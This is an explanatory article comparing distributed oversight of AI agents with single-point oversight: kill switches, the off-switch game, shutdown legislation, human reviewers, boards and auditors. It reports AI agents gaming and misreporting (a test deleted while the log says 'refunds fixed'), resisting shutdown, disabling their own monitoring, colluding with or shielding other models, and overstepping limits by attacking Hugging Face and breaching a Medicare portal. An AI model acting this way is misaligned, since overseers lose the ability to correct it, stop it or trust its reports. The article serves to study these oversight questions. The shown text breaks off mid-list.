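# Distributed and Single-Point Oversight of AI: Can Many Aligned Agents Detect a Misaligned One?

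## What distributed oversight is and why more overseers might help

In distributed oversight of AI, several overseers watch the same AI systems, and any one overseer can raise the alarm. The overseers may be people, organisations or other AI systems. In one much-discussed version, many AI systems that have all read the same rules work side by side and can check one another. The usual alternative is to rely on a single human supervisor, board or off switch.

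Suppose a company assigns twenty AI agents to work on its payment software. All are given the same rules, which forbid changing a test just to make it pass and require an agent that cannot fix the code to say so in a shared log. One agent fails to fix the refund code, deletes the test, and writes "refunds fixed" in the log. The human supervisor later reads a summary that shows only passes. Another agent, working on invoices, opens the same folder and finds the test missing. It has also read the rules, and if it tells the supervisor, the company learns of the deletion before a customer loses a refund.

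Teams like this exist, mostly in simple forms. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals, describes most present-day cases as teams of agents under a single actor. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run a swarm of agents that searched software for security flaws and learned to specialise as they worked. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) found that organisations rarely link agents on purpose outside programming. Their agents still interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

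### The terms

An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction. Reid and colleagues describe agents as working in a loop of planning, acting and observing the result. Developers build agents on a trained model, called the *base model*, and many agents can be copies of the same base model.

A *misaligned agent* pursues something its developers and users did not intend and would not approve of. Overseers can see an agent's conduct but not its aims, so they can directly catch only misconduct, and someone has to work out the cause afterwards. For example, the agent that deleted the refund test may have been *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. It may also have believed the test was obsolete, and the folder would look the same in both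 cases.

An *overseer* is any person, body or AI system that checks an agent's conduct and can raise an alarm or stop the agent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, divides this work into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. The invoice agent did the monitoring, though nobody had assigned it that job.

In *single-point oversight*, one overseer or mechanism decides, so if it fails, the whole system of oversight fails. Even a board of nine people is a single point if nothing can happen until the board votes. In *distributed oversight*, any of several overseers can notice a problem and raise it.

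A *shared reference* is a text or record that all the agents read and can use to judge one another. The company's rulebook is one, and its log of work is another. A real example of a shared text is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which states the values and priorities Anthropic wants its models to have. It covers cases where one copy of Claude directs other copies as subagents, so a whole team can work under the same text.

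### The argument and what it assumes

*Preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory*, a forum post from early 2026, proposes asking how to keep any single AI from being able to do irreparable harm alone, instead of how to build one AI that always does the right thing. The post's answer is mutual monitoring. Its model is constitutional government, with separated powers and veto points. Reid and colleagues point to a more modest version in firms, the old practice of separating duties so that nobody can both start and approve a consequential action. They also give a reason to use machines as overseers, which is that agents act faster than human reviewers can follow.

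With a shared reference, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every agent knows the standard, because every agent has read it.
2. Each agent sees some of what the others do.
3. A departure is therefore visible, as a difference between the conduct and the standard.
4. One honest witness with a working way to report is enough to expose it.

The first step assumes that most of the agents are aligned. An agent can read a rule and still break it, as the one that deleted the test did. The argument holds only if such agents are exceptions, and Anthropic warns that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values from training, possibly without being aware of it. If the flaw is in the base model and all twenty agents are copies, there may be none that would report the problem honestly.

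The second step assumes that the overseeing agents can see the conduct that matters. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems (2025)* objects that an individual agent sees only its own part of the conversation, so it cannot detect threats that exist only across the whole system, such as coordinated manipulation. The paper proposes a separate layer of monitoring agents that can see everything. This solves the visibility problem, but if the layer has only one monitor, the system returns to single-point oversight.

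The third step assumes that overseers make mistakes independently. No single overseer catches everything, so the group's advantage depends on one overseer catching what another missed. Overseers have *correlated errors* when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety (2025)* argues for spreading detection across a network of agents, but cautions that supervising models resemble the models they supervise and can inherit their biases.

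The fourth step rests on two unstated assumptions, that the witness reports and that someone acts on the report. A witness may stay silent because of *collusion*, meaning cooperation between an overseer and the overseen, or among the overseen, against the interest of those who set up the oversight. It may also have good reasons to stay silent. Anthropic notes that Claude often has limited context and may not know whether suspicious activity has a legitimate explanation or whether others already know of it. Anthropic prefers that Claude raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own, which suits a scheme that relies on reports, provided someone is there to receive them.

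*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) defines oversight by the power to act. A system has "peer k-oversight" if, on every path to a harmful outcome, at least k agents each had, at some point, a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. In the paper's example, six factories discharge waste one after another, each into one of the two lakes it borders. The fish in a lake die only if all four factories on its shore discharge there. If one agent controls all six factories, it can always save the fish, but nobody else can if that agent goes wrong. If three agents each control a suitable pair of factories, then for every disaster there are two agents that could have prevented it. Peer 2-oversight therefore guards against one rogue agent, and (k+1)-oversight guards against k colluding agents.

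Their main theorem is that if any division of control achieves k-oversight, then some division among just k agents achieves it too. This is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes to gain safety by adding overseers. In this model, oversight depends on which agent controls which step. But the model covers only what agents are able to do. An agent that could have saved the fish may not have noticed that they were in danger, and having more overseers might help with noticing.

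*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the whole approach, arguing that such schemes mostly add complexity until the point of failure is hard to see. Its sharpest objection is that the monitors must be clever enough to understand every trick the monitored AIs might use, yet limited enough that nobody need worry about betrayal by the monitors. *Redundant AI Alignment*, a forum post, raises a milder doubt with a mathematical model of many copies of a mostly aligned AI keeping each other in check. In that model, the copies probably help at first but less over time, and under some assumptions they make things worse.

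### The arithmetic for independent overseers

How much numbers could help is easy to calculate if the overseers really do err independently. Let *d* be the *detection rate*, the share of real misconduct that an overseer flags, and *f* the *false alarm rate*, the share of acceptable conduct that an overseer wrongly flags. One overseer misses a given piece of misconduct with probability 1 − d. All n of them miss it with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, so at least one flags it with probability

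1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

If five mediocre overseers each have d = 0.6 and f = 0.05, all five miss misconduct with probability 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, so the group catches about 99% of it. By the same calculation, the group also flags 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of acceptable conduct.

The company could instead require three of the five to agree. There are ten ways to pick three overseers from five, so the chance that exactly three flag real misconduct is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 0.346. The chance is 0.259 for exactly four and 0.078 for all five, which makes the chance that at least three flag it 68%. For acceptable conduct, the same calculation gives about 0.1%.

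The last two columns below apply these rules to 10,000 actions, ten of which are misconduct, because percentages alone obscure how much the rules would differ in practice.

| Rule for an alarm | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Misconduct caught, of 10 | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One overseer alone | 60% | 5% | 6.0 | about 500 |
| Any one of five | 99% | 23% | 9.9 | about 2,260 |
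| Any two of five | 91% | 2.3% | 9.1 | about 226 |
| Any three of five | 68% | 0.1% | 6.8 | about 12 |

Under the any-one rule, the supervisor gets well over 2,000 false reports for ten true ones and will probably stop reading them. Requiring three flags reduces the reports to a manageable number but misses about a third of the misconduct. For these numbers, two of five looks like the best compromise, since it produces far fewer false reports than a lone overseer and misses far less misconduct. But the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. One flag should be enough to have someone look at a folder, but the company will want more agreement before shutting down a hospital's booking system. It can also use both rules, requiring one flag for a look and three for a shutdown.

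The other assumptions fit into the same formula. Let s be the share of conduct an overseer can see, r the chance that it reports what it notices, and a the chance that someone acts on a report. If any single flag counts, the probability that misconduct leads to action is

a × (1 − (1 − s × r × d)ⁿ).

Limited visibility and reluctance to report are inside the bracket, so adding overseers can make up for them. If each of the five overseers sees only a random quarter of the conduct and reports everything it notices, the chance that at least one flags misconduct falls from 99% to 56%. Getting back to 99% takes 29 such overseers, and false alarms then reach 31%. Adding overseers doesn't help with conduct that none of them can see, or with *a*, which is outside the bracket. If the supervisor acts on four reports in five, the system stops at most 80% of misconduct however many agents are watching,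 and many false alarms would probably make the supervisor act on a smaller share of reports.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The three-of-five rule is a majority vote, and the mathematics of majority votes on matters of fact goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem for voters who are each right with the same probability, greater than one half, and who are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time in a group of five, 85% in a group of 25 and 98% in a group of 101.

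Adding two voters to an odd-sized group shows why. The newcomers can change the result only if the existing voters split by a single vote and both newcomers vote with the losing side. They are p/(1 − p) times as likely to turn a wrong verdict into a right one as to do the reverse. At p = 0.6 this ratio is 1.5, so each added pair makes the group more accurate. If p is below 0.5, the ratio is below 1 and each added pair makes the group less accurate.

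The version of the theorem that treats each state of the facts separately requires a juror to be right more often than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. For overseers, this means d must exceed one half and f must be below it. Overseers may well fail the first condition when misconduct is subtle. With d = 0.4, a lone overseer catches 40% of misconduct, but a majority of five catches 32% and a majority of 25 only 15%. Under the any-one rule, five such overseers produce at least one flag 92% of the time. Majority voting is therefore a poor way to find misconduct that most overseers miss, though the any-one rule again produces more false alarms.

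The independence premise can fail even when jurors never speak to each other. They heard the same witnesses and think in the same concepts, so they can make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these shared influences common causes and gives a revised theorem that allows for them. Larger groups still do better, but their reliability approaches a limit below certainty. That limit is the probability that the shared facts favor the right answer, plus half the probability that they favor neither answer. If the company's log is misleading in one case out of ten and helpful in the other nine, the reliability of a thousand agents judging by that log is close to the limit of 90%, and adding another thousand barely improves it.

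### What a shared reference adds, and what it cannot

With a shared rulebook, the overseers all answer the same question, so it makes sense to compare and count their verdicts. Without one, an agent might flag the refund agent for being slow, another for untidy code and a third for the deleted test, and the three flags would not amount to agreement about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about elections, where voters may differ over whether they are judging who best promotes the public good or who best satisfies the citizens' preferences. A rulebook also makes reports shorter. The supervisor can check "Rule 12, refund test, deleted this afternoon" in a minute. A record of work helps in a different way, by widening what each agent can see, which is the s in the formula.

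Neither kind of reference settles how it should be interpreted. Suppose an agent deletes a test because the feature it covered no longer exists. The rule against changing tests could be read as forbidding this or as allowing it as routine cleanup. Five agents from five developers might disagree, and the supervisor would at least learn that the rule is unclear. Five copies of one base model will probably interpret the rule the same way, right or wrong, so their unanimous verdict is little more informative than one copy's.

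More detailed rules help up to a point. Anthropic observes that sticking closely to rules makes behaviour more predictable and harder to manipulate but can generalise poorly to situations nobody anticipated, and its constitution leaves a great deal to judgment. Mutual oversight becomes harder the more a text relies on judgment, because two honest agents can more easily disagree about whether a third has departed from it, and a departure is harder to tell from a difference of opinion. Narrow rules make departures easier to identify but give no guidance on cases their writers did not foresee.

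All the overseers also share the text. If its writers made a mistake in it, or someone alters it without authority, every agent that judges faithfully by it will approve the same wrong conduct.

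## Kill switches

A kill switch is a way to stop an AI system quickly. It is usually a form of single-point oversight, because one person or body decides whether to use it. In practice, using it means taking ordinary technical steps. The company in the payment example could revoke the refund agent's credentials so that the agent can no longer open the code. If that were not enough, the company could stop the agent's processes, disconnect the server from the network or cut the power.

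### How a switch works and who holds it

Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes how AI could have similar switches at every level from the chips to the communications network. At each level the action can be narrow or broad. An operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and can block one internet address or cut the connections between many.

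Each level also has its own holder, who may not be the model's developer. For example, a developer can close accounts, but a cloud company may own the chips. If a criminal misuses a commercial model through an ordinary account, the developer can probably deal with it alone. But an agent that has escaped containment without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, which Feldgoise and colleagues warn need more coordination.

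A kill switch works only if someone notices the trouble in time, decides to act, and reaches every copy of the agent. Reaching every copy is difficult even with a reliable switch. Suppose the payment company's switch works 99% of the time on any one agent, and failures are independent. The chance that it stops all twenty agents is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one time in five at least one agent keeps running. The company at least knows where its twenty agents are. But if a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy on their own machines, and the developer's switch can't stop those copies.

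In June 2026, export controls had nearly the effect of a government-ordered shutdown. The US Commerce Department placed them on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). They restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. The episode suggests that a developer can withdraw a model it hosts itself, though perhaps only from all its users at once.

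### The off-switch game

A switch is of little use if the agent prevents people from using it. Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's goals so that it would accept being switched off, but at best this made the agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) later found a positive reason for an agent to leave its switch alone, which depends on the agent being unsure what the human wants.

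In the game, an agent is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The agent aims to do what is best for the human but does not know U. It can act immediately, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, proposing the action and waiting for the human to either permit it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human who knows U will permit the action if U is +10 and press the switch if U is −20, so deferring to the human is the agent's best option, worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

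The same holds for any belief about U. A rational human turns the outcome into whichever is larger, U or 0, and the average of that is never less than the better of the agent's other two options:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The proof is that max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. Deferring is strictly better if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. The human's decision gives the agent information. If the human presses the switch, the action must have been bad, and the agent is better off not having taken it. A power cut caused by lightning would give the agent no such information, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one.

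### What the result depends on

The result holds only if the human chooses correctly and the agent is unsure. The table below relaxes both conditions and assumes that the human chooses wrongly with a fixed probability, whatever the stakes.

| Agent's belief about U | Human's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Defer | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% +10, 40% −20 | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 | Defer |
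| 60% +10, 40% −20 | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 | Defer |
| 60% +10, 40% −20 | 50% | −2 | 0 | −1 | Switch off |
| 90% +10, 10% −20 | 0% | 7 | 0 | 9 | Defer |
| 90% +10, 10% −20 | 20% | 7 | 0 | 6.8 | Act at once |
| Certain of +10 | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | Act or defer |
| Certain of +10 | 20% | 10 | 0 | 8 | Act at once |

An agent that is 60% sure the action is good will defer to a human who errs up to about 43% of the time. At 90% the limit drops to about 18%, and an agent that is certain will defer only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this last point in general. They give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows quite well what it should do and the toddler does not.

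But a confident agent may be wrong. If U is −20 and the agent is certain that it is +10, the agent bypasses a fallible human when people most need the switch. How reliably an agent defers therefore depends on how accurately it judges its own uncertainty.

A fixed error rate is a harsh assumption, since people presumably take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore model the human as permitting an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic human. With β = 10, the human in the first example blocks the good action 27% of the time but permits the bad one only 12% of the time, and deferring is worth about 3.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that this formula is also usually unrealistic. It derives the agent's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the choice depends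 on just five statistics.

Waiting also carries no penalty in the game. In the 90% example, a perfect human improves the outcome by only 2, from 7 to 9, so the agent does better to act at once if the delay would reduce the outcome by more than 2. This may be common, because agents work much faster than people.

For catching a misaligned agent, though, the theorem's most important assumption is that the agent wants what is good for the human. Suppose instead that the agent gains 5 from the action regardless of how it affects anyone else. In the first example, a rational human permits the action 60% of the time, so deferring is worth 3 to this agent and acting at once is worth 5. It will bypass the switch if it can, and a more rational human does not help. The theorem is useful for building an agent that accepts correction, but it offers no protection against an agent whose builders failed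 to do so.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more pessimistic theorem, which Thorstad (2026) explains and questions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thornley's agent can try to prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button, and some replies to Thornley reject it. Thorstad also gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting but will drop it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running, yet prefer to stop once someone asks. But Thorstad argues that the technical methods proposed for making agents accept shutdown greatly reduce their performance.

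In experiments, some leading models have resisted shutdown in some situations, although clearer instructions reduced or eliminated the resistance. Thorstad accepts these findings but thinks they are weak evidence about situations where an agent could cause a catastrophe.

### Legal requirements for a stop function

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and policing. The people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The law therefore gives a switch to the staff who supervise each system, but does not create a central switch for AI in general.

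The duty does not yet apply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and left the human oversight obligations unchanged. Some other high-risk systems have until August 2028. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that the EU has only gained time.

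In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down completely, along with any derivatives under the developers' control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than the risks of their use. But in November 2026 he published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

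The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. It would initially cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. When setting the detailed rules, the government would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its work to a backup system, as well as the risk of a shutdown disrupting critical infrastructure.

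The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The definition includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also includes sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction and a model hiding its actions from a monitor. A company that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

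The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, according to Hale (2026) in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. A purely national switch would in any case do little about systems that run abroad.

### The case for the switch

The strongest argument for a kill switch is that it requires no trust in other AIs. It stops all twenty of the payment company's agents regardless of their judgments, so the correlated errors that seriously weaken mutual monitoring don't affect it.

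A kill switch is also simple enough to test. The company can shut everything down on a quiet Sunday and check whether anything is still running. Testing whether nineteen agents would report the twentieth is much harder. A shutdown drill tests the mechanism, but it gives less evidence of how an agent would behave if it had a reason to resist.

The person who uses the switch can also be held accountable. Under the House bill, the Secretary would have to report and explain each order to Congress. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and could go to court, but would have to obey in the meantime. It is hard to see how anyone would hold a loose network of agents accountable in the same way.

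Supporters argue that a kill switch should help the industry too. In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network compared the switch to the brakes that allow cars to go fast, and predicted that developers able to shut down their agents would win customers. His prediction seems plausible if the developer controls the switch, but customers may be less keen on one that lets a government withdraw a model they depend on.

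The opposite worry is that a single holder of a kill switch can be wrong, slow or self-interested. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) complain that lawmakers want kill switches but leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill answers some of these questions, but it gives the decision to one department.

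### Why a switch cannot raise the alarm

Even with a perfect kill switch, the payment company's supervisor might not stop the refund agent, because the summary they see shows only passes and gives them no reason to use the switch. In the formula from the previous section, a good switch raises *a*, the chance that someone acts on a report, but not *s*, *r* or *d*, which determine whether there is a report. If a lone overseer sees everything and reports everything it notices but detects only 60% of misconduct, a perfect switch can stop at most 60% of it.

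A refinery's shutdown system avoids this problem because it has its own detector, a gauge that measures pressure, and everyone agrees on what reading is dangerous. Nobody has an equally reliable gauge for misalignment. The company could connect the switch directly to an automatic monitor, but with the 5% false alarm rate used earlier, 10,000 actions would trigger about 500 needless shutdowns to catch six real cases. Putting a person between the monitor and the switch avoids most of these shutdowns but adds a delay, which matters when the agent is fast.

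Legal powers to order a shutdown also depend on detection. Feldgoise and colleagues note that whoever issues an order must know where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Secretary can act only after determining that an incident has occurred, and a company's 15 days to report an incident begin only when it becomes aware of it. The bill also excludes anything that happens within structured testing, so it is unclear how it would treat an agent that breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. California's recommendations would do more to improve detection, since they combine the shutdown power with independent testing and wider reporting of incidents.

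An agent can also leave the switch alone and interfere with the warnings that would prompt someone to use it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two recent incidents in which its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during routine work. If no warning arrives, whoever holds the switch may assume that all is well.

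In the Anthropic case of June 2026, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. But outside researchers cannot watch thousands of agents all day, and a company that wants constant monitoring will probably use other AI systems for much of it. Deciding when to use the kill switch would then require trusting those systems, and some of them may protect another model from shutdown instead of reporting it.

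## Human overseers, oversight boards and outside auditors

In most companies, a warning about an AI agent starts as a line in a log and has to pass through several people before it reaches anyone who can stop the agent. A reviewer has to notice it, a safety team has to take it seriously, and someone has to tell the managers or directors who can halt the work. Outside auditors usually get involved after an incident has happened.

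These overseers form a chain in which each person must pass a warning on, so adding people makes it less likely to get through. In the earlier table, any one of the five overseers could raise the alarm. If each of four people in the chain passes on a true warning 90% of the time, it gets through about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A fifth person lowers this to 59%.

### The human reviewer

Suppose the payment company's twenty agents take 10,000 actions a day between them, and the supervisor needs thirty seconds to judge each one. Judging them all would take 83 hours a day, enough work for eleven full-time reviewers. In eight hours, the supervisor can check about 960 actions. If these are a random sample and the supervisor detects 60% of the misconduct in it, they will catch about 6% of all misconduct.

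*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes what a reviewer has to follow, including the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it chose and its exchanges with other parts of the system. This material is dense and arrives faster than people can read it. The reviewer is often also the user, who wants the job finished. Many agents ask the user for permission as they work, and users who approve one request after another stop looking closely at what they are approving. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue.

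An attentive reviewer may still trust the agent too much. People tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong, which is known as automation bias. They are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, who found that experienced developers took shortcuts when supervising coding agents. For example, the developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The second shortcut would fail at the payment company, where the code passes because the agent deleted the test.

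Reviewers may also get worse with time. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening to people who oversee AI agents. Some of their evidence is indirect, coming from doctors who used AI during colonoscopies and people who used chatbots to write essays. The developers' shortcuts are more direct evidence. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives the user a result to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan.

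They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The reviewer's detection rate could then fall even with the same effort.

A company can at least measure that rate by planting known errors in the agents' work and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20, the best estimate is 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Real misconduct may also be harder to spot than planted errors, because an agent may try to hide it. Other remedies include asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the agent's, rotating them between tasks, and choosing reviewers who gain nothing from approving the work. Some of these may be unpopular. Mitchell and colleagues cite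 early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI.

### The safety team

A reviewer who finds something odd will usually pass it to a safety or security team, which has more context and may be able to stop a test or a training run. But the team still has to recognise what the reviewer has found. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critique of OpenAI's governance by staff of two advocacy groups, collects the warnings that came before the attack.

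In May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, and the attack followed within days. For these tests, OpenAI had not switched on the automated monitors that read agents' reasoning.

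The warnings had therefore reached people who could have acted on them. Extra overseers would have helped only if they had understood the warnings better or been able to insist on a halt. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face, the victim, had in effect acted as the overseer by disclosing the attack publicly.

Safety teams also depend on their employer. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they believe they acted within the company's norms and worry that former colleagues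 are now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to report a problem.

### How long a warning took to reach the Australian government

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

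| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
| From that record to an email to the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

More than half of the delay may have passed before anyone at OpenAI knew about the breach. The company found it only when it later reviewed billions of agent runs. A person or another AI system watching the agent at the time might have reduced those 54 days to hours.

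More reviewers inside OpenAI would have done little to shorten the next 29 days, when the company knew about the breach and the government did not, unless one of them could contact the government directly. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to work out what the agent had done. A reporting deadline would address the delay more directly. The 15-day deadline in the House kill-switch bill would have roughly halved it, if the bill covered a breach of this kind.

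The last nine days show how easily a warning can get lost even after it leaves the company. OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). In October a US government task force on AI told companies to report such incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

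### Two kinds of board oversight

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. In 2024, OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, which Fortune (2025) described as a panel of four people with the power to halt releases.

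The committee has used this power. Kolter testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI in most other respects, describes this as encouraging.

The committee's limited information is a bigger problem than its formal power. Under the 2024 arrangement, the company's leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. It is not publicly known whether anyone told them about the warnings in May and June. The focus on releases is also a poor fit for the July attack, which happened during testing, and the Medicare agent, which was internal. Still, the committee's remit covers how OpenAI develops its models,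 and it has a right of approval over some safety and security decisions, though OpenAI has not explained publicly how far that right goes.

It is only partly independent. Under agreements that OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when making safety and security decisions. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* counts only two of eleven who do not, Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment to the committee is some evidence that OpenAI has not filled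 it with loyalists. He also urged outsiders to judge AI companies by behaviour and results they can verify for themselves.

According to Fortune's October 2026 article on Anthropic's filing to go public, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, while a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so they have less reason than most directors to care about the share price. The trust's power has no end date but can change by amendment.

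OpenAI's committee can stop a particular model, while Anthropic's trust can replace the company's directors. Replacing directors is a serious threat to a board that ignores safety, but a slow way to deal with an agent that is misbehaving now. The trustees would also need to learn of the problem first.

### Outside auditors

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with the White House, and in December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team that monitors model safety, an external auditor, and a published timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board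 committee that reviews compliance.

The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. How much the auditors can do will depend heavily on what the companies let them see. The investigation of the July attack gives some idea of what access to ask for.

Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, carried out that investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July:

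- They would answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI proposed the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed.
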